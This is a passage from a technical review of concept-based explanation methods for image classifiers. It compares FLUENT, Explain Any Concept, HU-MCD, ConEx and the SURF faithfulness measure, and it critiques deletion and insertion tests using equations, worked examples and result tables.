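The patch may also miss the concept when it is present. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024) covered parts of birds in photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed. Covering the relevant part changed the scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. A model could still report the tail's colour with the tail hidden, by inferring it from the head and body. FLUENT's detectors are different models, but they also receive features of the whole picture, and Mirhaji and colleagues did not measure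 how accurately the detectors' highlights were placed.

The group had made such a measurement for an earlier system. In *HuTCH*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues compared highlights of body hair on bees and narrow waists on wasps with regions marked by an expert. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.275 for the better version of the method and 0.155 for a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. The highlights were therefore closer to what a teacher would point to. But the saliency map was meant to show what mattered to the classifier, so its lower overlap with the expert's regions isn't evidence that it did this badly.

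Checking FLUENT's rules against expert labels has a similar limit. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that agreement with outside annotations supports an explanation's faithfulness only if we assume the model already tracks the world correctly. With the bees, we would have to assume that the classifier uses the entomologist's criteria, which is what a sceptical user wants to find out.

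Accounting for detector errors when calculating confidence is an older idea than FLUENT, and it can support claims about the system being explained. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a statistical method for explanations that weight concepts, because such explanations are known to be noisy. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) explained why a game-playing program rejected a move that a person had suggested, for example because a skull stood in the way. The confidence also allowed for errors in the concept detectors, but the evidence came from trying the move in many situations in the program's own model of the game. Whenever the move worked without the supposed condition, the probability that the condition was necessary went down. A similar test for the bees could recolour the thorax from green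 to brown and record whether the classifier changed its label.

### A lesson about bees or an account of the classifier

For someone who wants to learn to identify bees, a justification may be better than a faithful explanation. If a classifier recognised sweat bees by the flowers, a faithful explanation would teach the learner poor biology. FLUENT's rules come from experts, and its reference pictures show a beginner what "dense hair on the hind legs" looks like. FLUENT is also easier to check than a system that relies on a general vision-language model. Its detectors are opaque, but each has one narrow task and a measured error rate, and an entomologist can read and correct the rules. A confidence score, even an uncalibrated one, at least lets the learner see that other rules were possible.

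There is some evidence that explanations of this form can teach. Sreedharan and colleagues had students play a puzzle game in which a switch had to be on before a box would move. After a failed move, some students saw the missing condition in words and others saw a saliency map that included the switch. The first group finished the game in 44 seconds on average, and the second in 134. The students were learning the rules of the game, not how a classifier worked, so the result is relevant to FLUENT as a teaching tool. Mirhaji and colleagues have not yet tested FLUENT on learners.

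A user who asks why the classifier said "sweat bee" may wrongly take the rule as the answer. This matters most when the explanation serves as evidence about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to decide whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A FLUENT rule for a skin lesion would name only features that dermatologists consider relevant, so it could not reveal that the classifier had relied on a ruler in the image. Ecologists may also want to know whether a classifier depends on the habitat in the background, and *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing explanations across different kinds of scene to find out.

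*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed how much a selective vocabulary can affect trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced an explanation that imitated its decisions using only acceptable features, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw its actual rules. Unlike this explanation, FLUENT's rules were not designed to mislead, but they leave out unwelcome features in the same way.

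Other evidence suggests that users are harder to fool. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and that even explanations true to the model could not make people trust a bad classifier. This is less reassuring for a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time on familiar photographs. If it relied on the flowers, users would see few errors to make them suspicious until someone photographed a bee on a different plant.

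The display could reduce the risk by saying "Sweat bees have a green head and thorax", which is a claim about bees, rather than "the classifier chose sweat bee because of the green head and thorax", which FLUENT has no evidence for. Mirhaji and colleagues suggest a user study that compares FLUENT with saliency maps, free text and no explanation. The study could also ask participants what the classifier would do if the thorax were brown, to test whether they had mistaken the expert's rule for the classifier's reason.

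## Explain Any Concept: learned image segments and a stand-in classifier

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned model to cut a picture into segments, hides different combinations of them, and scores each segment by how much it changes the classifier's output. FLUENT, by contrast, highlights a patch without checking whether the classifier would change its label if that patch were removed.

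Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) divides the photograph into segments by outlining the objects in it, including kinds of object absent from its training data. It receives only the photograph, so it would outline the same segments for any classifier. Sun and colleagues call each segment a concept, although it has no name and belongs to only one picture. The user sees the segments that best support the prediction, with the rest of the picture masked. If the classifier labels a picture as a train, the user may see a neat cut-out of the train.

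### Dividing the credit between segments

Scoring a segment by hiding it alone is unreliable. If a picture shows two zebras, hiding either one may not change the classifier's output, because the other is enough, so both would score zero. EAC instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. It averages a segment's effect over all possible combinations of other visible segments.

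Let $N$ be the set of $n$ segments, and let $u(S)$ be the classifier's probability for the predicted class when only the segments in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in probability from adding segment $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible reveal orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$.

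Suppose a picture has two segments, a train and the rails. The probability of "train" is 0.05 with both hidden, 0.55 with only the train visible, 0.25 with only the rails visible, and 0.95 with both. There are two orders of revealing them, so

$$\phi_{\text{train}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.55-0.05)+(0.95-0.25)\big] = 0.60$$

$$\phi_{\text{rails}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.25-0.05)+(0.95-0.55)\big] = 0.30$$

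The two values add up to 0.90, the difference between the probabilities for the full picture and the fully masked one. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) lists this as one of four properties that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The other three are that segments with the same effect in every combination get the same value, that a segment with no effect in any combination gets zero, and that a segment's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for each model.

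### A small model for each picture

A picture with 20 segments has more than a million combinations of segments, so Sun and colleagues drew 50,000 random samples instead of going through them all. Even with sampling, explaining one picture took more than 24 hours with a ResNet-50 as the classifier.

Their solution was to train a small surrogate for each picture, which they call a per-input equivalent (PIE). It only has to imitate the classifier on masked versions of that one picture, so it can be much simpler than the classifier. Its input is a list $b$ with a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each hidden one, and it has two parts:

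$$f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}(h(b))$$

The first part, $h$, is new and learns to predict the features the classifier would compute with those segments visible. The second part, $f_{\text{fc}}$, is a frozen copy of the classifier's final layer, which turns features into class scores. To train $h$, Sun and colleagues ran the classifier on a sample of masked pictures and adjusted $h$ until the surrogate gave probabilities similar to the classifier's. The surrogate could then evaluate the remaining combinations without processing any pixels.

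*Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model* (Zaval and Ozer, 2024) describes the learned part of Explain Any Concept's surrogate as a single linear layer. The final layer is also linear, so each visible segment adds a fixed amount to each class score. Revealing a segment therefore changes the odds between two classes by the same factor, whatever else is visible. A real classifier might take a long, thin shape as evidence for "oar" over "broom" next to water and the reverse next to a tiled floor, which this surrogate couldn't reproduce. Zaval and Ozer added a nonlinear layer so that a segment's effect can depend on which other segments are visible.

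### Results on ImageNet and COCO

Sun and colleagues tested EAC on ImageNet and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The insertion test starts from a fully masked picture, reveals the segments from most to least important, and averages the classifier's probability over these steps, so a higher score is better. The deletion test hides the segments in the same order, so a lower score is better. The table compares EAC with three competing methods.

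| Method | ImageNet insertion | COCO insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

The competing methods used superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, so its low insertion scores suggest that much of EAC's lead comes from SAM's segments. One segment can reveal a whole train, whereas a superpixel may reveal only part of a carriage. On deletion, EAC led the next best method by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO.

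A second experiment compared different surrogates:

| Model used to compute the Shapley values | ImageNet insertion | COCO insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO deletion | Seconds per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 81.8 | 87.1 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 245 |
| PIE without the shared final layer | 50.4 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 288 |
| Plain linear model | 78.1 | 74.9 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 36 |
| The classifier itself | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | more than 24 hours |

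Sharing the final layer clearly helps. A plain linear model comes fairly close on ImageNet in about a seventh of the time, but not on COCO insertion. (EAC's ImageNet deletion score is 23.8 in the main results and 12.5 here, a difference Sun and colleagues don't explain, so scores are best compared within each table.)

The last row, which matters most for faithfulness, is empty. Sun and colleagues say that with fewer samples the classifier's own Shapley values did much worse than the surrogate's, but they give no figures. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how close the surrogate's values are to the classifier's.

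In the human evaluation, six graduate students in relevant fields judged 200 pictures, each shown with eight explanations in random order. For each picture, three of them picked the explanation they found most understandable. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and they chose EAC for 137 of those (74.5%). DeepLIFT came second with 13. The test measures how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

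### Two places where the explanation can go wrong

SAM's segments may not be the units that the classifier uses. Suppose SAM had cut the train above into two segments, the front and the carriages, and either one alone affected the classifier as much as the whole train. The classifier and the picture would be the same, but the Shapley values would be 0.33 for the rails and 0.28 each for the front and the carriages. The rails would become the most important segment because the two parts of the train share the credit.

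Zhou, Xiao and Weng describe the same problem for individual pixels that belong to one object. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, conclude more generally that changing the units changes the explanation. Their method finds shapes with a fixed rule based on brightness, so it doesn't need a second learned model to divide the image. But its explanations use terms such as "a large elongated structure", which may mean little to a non-expert.

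A segment can also be too large. If the classifier recognised the train by a watermark across its side, and SAM outlined the train as a single object, the explanation would attribute the prediction to the train. It would look sensible to the user even though the prediction was made for a bad reason. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) avoids part of this problem by building a new classifier that takes SAM's segments as input, so that each segment's contribution can be read directly from the class score. This method doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

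The surrogate is the other source of error, because the Shapley values describe the classifier only as well as the surrogate matches it. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two probabilities, so even if every surrogate probability is within 0.05 of the classifier's, a Shapley value can be off by as much as 0.10. That is enough to reverse the ranking of the rails and the front of the train in the three-segment example. Researchers could measure this error directly on pictures with few segments. Ten segments give only 1,024 combinations, so they could run the classifier on all of them.

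### A black picture diagnosed as benign

In *LCE*, Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) adapted EAC to breast ultrasound and dropped the surrogate to avoid this loss of faithfulness. They limited the number of segments so they could compute the Shapley values with the classifier itself. They found that masking could mislead even without a surrogate.

Their classifier sorted ultrasound scans into normal, benign and malignant, and they had been hiding segments by painting them black. When they gave it an all-black image, it assigned a 96% probability to a benign tumour. Benign tumours look dark on ultrasound, so painting a segment black to remove evidence could also add evidence of a benign tumour.

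This can seriously distort the Shapley values, which add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full picture and the fully masked one. If the classifier gives a real benign tumour a probability of 0.98, all the segments together, including the tumour, can receive only 0.02 of credit. For a malignant diagnosis, a patch of healthy tissue could receive credit because revealing it removes a black patch that looked benign. Kong and colleagues replaced the black with random pixels that had the same mean and variance as the dataset. Random pixels look less like a tumour, but they are unlike anything in a normal scan. Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests in general partly because masked inputs can be so unlike real ones.

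The standard version of SAM also worked poorly on ultrasound. EAC's explanation often covered almost the whole scan, yet EAC got the best insertion score, 0.87 on a public dataset. Kong and colleagues switched to a version of SAM trained on medical images and used Grad-CAM and LIME to direct it to areas that seemed to influence the classifier's output. They also introduced a score that combines insertion and deletion and penalises large explanations. Their method scored 0.56, LIME 0.51 and EAC 0.18. The penalty is reasonable, since an explanation that covers the whole image doesn't show which parts influenced the output, but Kong and colleagues designed the score themselves, and it favours methods that highlight small areas.

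### HU-MCD: grouping segments by the classifier's features

EAC's segments belong to one picture, so it can't tell a user that the classifier generally relies on wheels to recognise cars. In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept SAM but looked for segments that recur across pictures. Their method, HU-MCD, works as follows:

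1. SAM cuts up 400 pictures of a class. The method keeps the finest set of segments in which each covers at least 1% of the picture.
2. The classifier processes each segment separately, and a clustering algorithm groups the segments whose features are similar. Each group is a concept.
3. For each concept, the method finds the directions in the classifier's feature space along which the group's features mainly vary.
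4. It splits the features of a new picture into one part per concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers.

SAM still draws the boundaries, but the classifier's own features now determine which segments belong together. The method also needs no surrogate. With $z$ for the features in the last layer and $w_c$ for the classifier's weights for class $c$, the class score splits exactly (apart from a constant):

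$$w_c \cdot z = \sum_k w_c \cdot z_k + w_c \cdot z_{\text{rest}}$$

The sum is correct even when the concepts are poor, because the remainder includes whatever they miss. If a score of 10 splits into 6 for wheels, 3 for windows and 1 for the remainder, the concepts account for most of it. With useless concepts, the remainder might be 9. Kumar and Ahuja use a linear surrogate to test separately how well the concepts alone reproduce the classifier's output. The split is exact only where the rest of the network is linear, so Grobrügge and colleagues applied it to the last layer.

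In step 2, the classifier must process a wheel on its own, unaffected by the rest of the picture. HU-MCD uses a masking scheme that passes the mask through the network along with the picture and, at each layer, discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. Segment edges are difficult because the original scheme fills a band around the segment with the average of nearby visible pixels, which could blur away the shape of a tyre. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer, so the classifier sees a narrow strip of the surroundings. For segments that cover more than 25% of the picture, it shrinks the mask, because a background with a bird-shaped hole would otherwise reveal the bird. Grobrügge and colleagues admit that the scheme is not flawless, and it is designed for convolutional networks.

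A study with 41 participants compared concepts from HU-MCD with those from ACE, an earlier method that groups superpixels, and MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted and five groups of example segments from the same class, and participants chose the group to which the region belonged. They were right 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD, while guessing would give about 20%. Participants also found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% and 50% for the other two.

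People can usually see what HU-MCD's segments have in common, but the study didn't ask them to predict what the classifier would do. On insertion and deletion tests with 500 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD, though its lead over MCD was small on insertion. It also found human hands as a concept for the class "tailed frog", which a developer would want to investigate.

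### ConEx: names for the segments

HU-MCD shows the user groups of segments but doesn't name them. ConEx, which Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) presented in *ConEx*, starts from names. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "black nose" for golden retrievers. GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a model that finds objects from a text description, then looks for each attribute in pictures of the class. It returns a mask if it finds the attribute and nothing if it doesn't. (A newer version of SAM, described in *SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), accepts short noun phrases directly.)

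ConEx keeps a proposed attribute only if it appears in at least 15% of the pictures of its class and its masks have at least 20% overlap with the outline of the object the class is named after. For ImageNet, 3,602 concepts passed both filters.

ConEx represents each concept as a direction in the classifier's feature space. To find this direction, it takes the average features of 100 segments that show the concept and subtracts the average features of 100 segments that show other concepts. In a new picture, it highlights places where the features match this direction and also contributed to the prediction, as measured by a relevance method like the one underlying CRP. It then blacks out the concept's region and uses the relative fall in probability as the concept's weight. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25.

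Blacking out regions carries the same risk as in the ultrasound study, that black may resemble one of the classes. Elisha and colleagues also tried noise, blur and patches from other pictures, and ConEx still did better than competing methods. This is reassuring for comparisons between methods on ordinary photographs, but black could still resemble a class in another dataset.

On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the next best method. Another test used artificial birds, which needed no masking because a program can draw the same bird without its beak or tail. The researchers used the birds' five parts as the concepts, so this tested how ConEx assigns importance, not the names that GPT-4o proposes. ConEx scored 0.64, the highest of the six methods, on how well a part's importance matched the effect of removing it. However,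 0.5 on this scale means no correlation, and 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

ConEx's user study had 58 participants and almost the same design as HU-MCD's. Participants correctly matched 72.1% of the highlighted regions with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. These results don't show that ConEx's concepts are easier to understand than HU-MCD's, which scored 70.2%, because ACE scored 15.6 points higher in this study than in the earlier one, so the participants or the questions must have differed. HU-MCD led ACE by 27 points in its study, and ConEx led ACE by 14 in this one. Elisha and colleagues did not compare ConEx with HU-MCD or EAC.

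The filter makes ConEx's vocabulary tidier and seems to improve its scores, since insertion fell to 56.8 with looser thresholds. Elisha and colleagues also hope that human-aligned concepts will keep incidental background features out of explanations, but a faithful explanation has to include the background if the classifier relies on it. GPT-4o is unlikely to propose "human hand" as an attribute of a tailed frog, and a hand would add little to the overlap with the frog's outline. HU-MCD could show a developer that the classifier may be using hands to recognise frogs, but ConEx probably would not.

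## SURF: testing whether concepts reproduce the classifier's output

HU-MCD and ConEx both rely on insertion and deletion scores to show that their concepts matter to the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja, who presented their work at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, consider deletion scores unreliable and propose a more direct test. If a set of concepts explains a prediction, simple arithmetic on those concepts should roughly reproduce the classifier's output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), is the error between the result of that arithmetic and the actual output.

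SURF applies to methods that find concepts without human labels. For each class, such a method picks a few directions in the classifier's feature space as concepts and gives each one an importance. For a new picture, each concept also has an activation, which measures how strongly the picture's features point in that direction. SURF uses only these activations and importances, not the picture itself or any names people have given the concepts.

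### A surrogate simple enough for a reader

To get from the explanation to an output, SURF multiplies each activation by its importance and adds up the results. With $p_{c,k}$ for the activation of concept $k$ of class $c$ and $\alpha_{c,k}$ for its importance, the surrogate's score for the class is

$$\hat y_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, p_{c,k}$$

Suppose a class has two concepts, with activations of 2 and 1 and importances of 1.5 and 0.5. The surrogate's score is $2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. If the classifier's score is 5, the explanation leaves 1.5 unaccounted for.

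The formula has the same form as the classifier's final layer, which computes each class score (apart from a constant) from the features $z$ and the class's weights $w_c$:

$$w_c \cdot z = \lVert w_c\rVert \left(\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert}\cdot z\right)$$

The right-hand side is one activation multiplied by one importance. Since the surrogate can reproduce the final layer exactly, any error must come from the explanation.

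Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in two ways, over a set $V$ of test pictures and all $C$ classes. The score error is the average difference between the scores, and the probability error compares the probabilities $p_c$ and $\hat p_c$ that follow from them:

$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{|V|\,C}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{c}|y_c - \hat y_c|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{c}|p_c - \hat p_c|$$

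The probability error is the share of the total probability, from 0 to 1, that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the classifier does. Suppose the example has three classes, and the classifier's scores are 5, 3 and 1 while the surrogate's are 3.5, 3 and 1. The classifier's probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the surrogate's are 59%, 36% and 5%. The score error is 0.5 and the probability error is 0.27. Both models rank the same class first, so a test that only compared their top classes would not detect the difference.

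Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each can miss mistakes by the surrogate. The score error can be low despite a large mistake on the predicted class if the mistakes on a hundred other classes are small. The probability error can be low even if the surrogate gets little right besides the predicted class. The score error also counts some harmless differences. Adding 1.5 to every class's score changes no probability but produces a score error of 1.5.

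### Work that the surrogate does for the explanation

Two earlier concept methods came with surrogates of their own. The one for ICE uses the concepts to rebuild the classifier's features, then runs the classifier's final layer on them. The one for ConceptSHAP trains a neural network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. (EAC's per-image surrogate had a different job, computing an explanation rather than grading one.)

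Kumar and Ahuja object that a person reading the explanation has neither the trained network nor the final layer. If a surrogate needs complex computation to get from the concepts to the output, the explanation gets credit for that computation, but the reader has to do it unaided. Studies of how understandable the concepts are don't measure this effort. The two older surrogates also don't use the importances, so wrong importances can't affect the result.

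To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation had one concept per class, taken directly from the weights of the final layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and then did the same to its concepts. Each cell gives the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the classifier had the same top class, followed by the probability error.

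| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's trained network | 9.0%; 0.865 | 9.0%; 0.865 | 97.6%; 0.125 |
| ICE's rebuilt features | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | 3.3%; 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%; 0 | 97.5%; 0.862 | 1.3%; 0.883 |

The trained network rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. The perfect explanation's activations were the class scores themselves, up to a constant and a fixed factor for each class, so missing information wasn't the problem. The cause was probably poor training. With a different training objective, the same network matched the top class only about 6% of the time for both explanations. A learned surrogate can therefore be misleading because it learns to compensate for a bad explanation or because it fails to learn how to use a good one.

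With random importances, ICE's surrogate still gave a perfect result, while SURF's probability error rose to 0.862. SURF's top class still matched the classifier's for 97.5% of the pictures, so counting matching top classes reveals little about this error.

This is good evidence against the two older surrogates and weaker evidence for SURF. SURF was bound to give the perfect explanation an error of zero, because that explanation is the final layer rewritten in SURF's own form. Real explanations fall between perfect and random, and the check doesn't show that SURF ranks them correctly. Kumar and Ahuja also left deletion tests out of the comparison, so we don't know how well those tests would have done.

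The perfect explanation would be useless to a reader because its only concept for "zebra" is the direction that the final layer uses to recognise zebras. It amounts to saying that the picture scored high on "zebra" because it looked like a zebra. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF should always accompany an assessment of how interpretable the concepts are.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. The methods include HU-MCD, its predecessor MCD, and sparse autoencoders.

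| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. With other classifiers, the sparse autoencoder's probability error was 0.226 for InceptionV3 and 0.567 for VGG11. Kumar and Ahuja also tested a vision transformer that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Age estimates recovered from the sparse autoencoder's concepts differed from the transformer's own by 3.67 years on average. That is a large gap, given that the transformer's estimates missed people's real ages by 5.14 years.

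One reason for the errors is that most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, while SURF also tests those concepts on pictures of other classes. For example, the concepts for "cat" have to produce a suitably low score for a photograph of a car. Another reason is that methods such as HU-MCD need a remainder to get the exact class score, and SURF leaves it out because the user can't see what it stands for.

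When a classifier labels a photograph "car", the probability it gives that label depends on the scores for all classes. Errors on other classes, such as "cat", therefore matter if the explanation is meant to account for the classifier's confidence. For a user who only wants to know what counted towards "car", the error on that class alone would be more informative.

SURF can also be unfair to methods whose importances are not meant as weights. CRAFT's importance measures how much of the variation in the classifier's output is due to a concept. This can rank the concepts correctly, but multiplying it by an activation won't generally give a class score. CRAFT's error of 0.878 may therefore come partly from a mismatch of units. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that a reader can't recover the output from those numbers either. That criticism is fair if the explanation is meant to account for the score,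 but not if it is only meant to list the most important concepts.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes this point more generally by proving that any two of three common faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This is true even of two closely related measures, one that removes the highlighted part of the input and one that keeps only that part. The choice of measure therefore has to depend on what the explanation is meant to show about the model.

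The argument that a surrogate should represent the reader's own reasoning also has limits. With five concepts for each of 101 classes, the surrogate requires 505 multiplications, too many for a reader to do mentally. SURF's surrogate is much simpler than its rivals, but it doesn't model how people read explanations. *ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, comes closer by having a simulator predict the model's output from the explanation, so the result also depends on how well the explanation communicates its concepts. However, a capable simulator may fill gaps in the explanation with information from outside it, as a complex surrogate can.

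### More concepts, not always more faithful

Researchers have usually set the number of concepts by convention, for example 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the Caltech-101 experiment with increasing numbers of concepts and found that explanations became more faithful for only two of the seven methods, although one would expect this in general. More concepts also give the reader more to take in.

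As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, and that point is a sensible place to stop adding them. The sparse autoencoder improved at first, then fluctuated. The other four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors. If a method like these gives an unfaithful explanation, adding concepts may make it longer without making it more faithful.

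HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both used few concepts, but less faithful when they used more. Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD better on deletion tests. People can work with only a handful of concepts, so the range where HU-MCD is more faithful is probably the one that matters to users.

### The case against deletion tests

One reason Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests is that there is no clean way to delete a concept. The replacement would have to remove that concept completely and leave all the others untouched, and neither painting a region grey nor setting an activation to zero guarantees this. In the ultrasound study, black paint even resembled a benign tumour.

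The other reason is that deletion produces inputs unlike any the classifier met in training, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real pictures. An earlier study cited in the paper changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs only. Explanations that relied on such inputs then failed to reveal the undesirable features that the model used on real ones. Setting concepts to zero inside a classifier carries the same risk, because the resulting features may be ones that no real picture produces.

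Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the ranking of heatmap methods in deletion tests depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They tested more than 15 methods with a ResNet50 and over 2,000 pictures, changing only the replacement.

They proved that this happens even with a linear model. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, where the pixel values are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by 3 for the first pixel and 5 for the second. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 reverses the ranking, changing the score on average by 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. Both tests are valid, but zeroing measures how much a pixel contributes to the score, while noise measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel.

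Insertion tests gave more stable rankings, but they did so by relying mostly on pictures far from the training data. Picard and colleagues found that these pictures contributed about 80% of the insertion score, while pictures close to the training data contributed about 80% of the deletion score. Insertion therefore favours explanations that quickly turn a blank picture into something recognisable. This may help explain why EAC's lead is much larger on insertion than on deletion.

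Filling the gap with realistic scenery doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model removes the snow and fills the gap to match its surroundings, it will probably add more snow. The classifier will then still predict "husky", and the correct explanation, that it relies on snow, will look wrong.

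Picard and colleagues make a separate replacement image for each classifier by adjusting the image's pixels until the features that reach the final layer are as close to zero as possible. These images removed information more effectively than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. They concede that the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best image.

### Repairing deletion instead of abandoning it

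A different approach, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important from the training images, then retrains the classifier on the altered images. If accuracy still falls, the reason can't be that the classifier was never trained on images with missing pixels. But ROAR requires training a new classifier for every explanation method, and the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class.

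Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both problems by fine-tuning the classifier once, with one randomly chosen square patch missing from half of the training pictures. They then delete each patch of a test picture in turn and check whether the patches a heatmap rates highest are the ones whose removal lowers the score most. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 barely changed its accuracy on complete pictures (76.1% before, 76.9% after). When the most damaging patch was missing, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%.

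Those 12 points suggest that an ordinary deletion test overstates how much information a patch held. Accuracy fell partly because the classifier was unfamiliar with blank squares, although the fine-tuned classifier may also have learned to use the rest of the picture better. Hesse and colleagues warn that their guarantee against leaking the class doesn't cover gaps that follow an object's outline. Their fix therefore can't simply be applied to methods such as EAC that hide SAM's segments.

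In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) also fine-tune a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs. At test time they remove only a random part of what the explanation marks, and never more than they masked during fine-tuning. To check the measure, they degraded an explanation method step by step, so that they knew the correct ranking. Their measure recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did, while plain deletion sometimes rated completely random explanations above correct ones. This check is more demanding than the one for SURF because it includes explanations that are only somewhat worse than others. The drawback of fine-tuning is that the result applies to a modified copy, and someone still has to show that the copy uses the same evidence as the original.

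Other researchers add a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen ones, so that the general effect of removing concepts doesn't count as evidence for the explanation. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses a similar control and regenerates the input without the concept instead of leaving a gap. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of detectors for faked media, includes a test that gives one input the concept values of another and checks whether the detector's prediction changes to match. It did in 87.34% of cases. The values all come from real inputs, but a mixture of two inputs may still be unlike anything the detector would receive in practice.

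Kumar and Ahuja's objections are also weaker in the final layer, the only place where SURF works. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the class score there is a sum of the concepts' contributions. Deletion therefore has a clear meaning, since setting a concept to zero lowers the sum by exactly its contribution. They prove that four ways of computing importance, including Integrated Gradients, give the best possible deletion score in that layer.

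But the same arithmetic makes the test easy to pass. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) subtracts the contributions of the top concepts from a score that is the sum of all the contributions, then reports how far the score falls, which must equal the amount subtracted. In the example with a score of 5, deleting the two concepts would lower the score by 3 and then by 0.5. The order is right, but the test doesn't reveal the missing 1.5, which SURF would report.

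For the final layer, SURF is the better test of whether the concepts account for the output. It doesn't replace tests that change the picture, because it takes the activations as given and so can't show whether a "wheel" concept responds to the wheels or to the road under them.

### Earlier layers and wrong names

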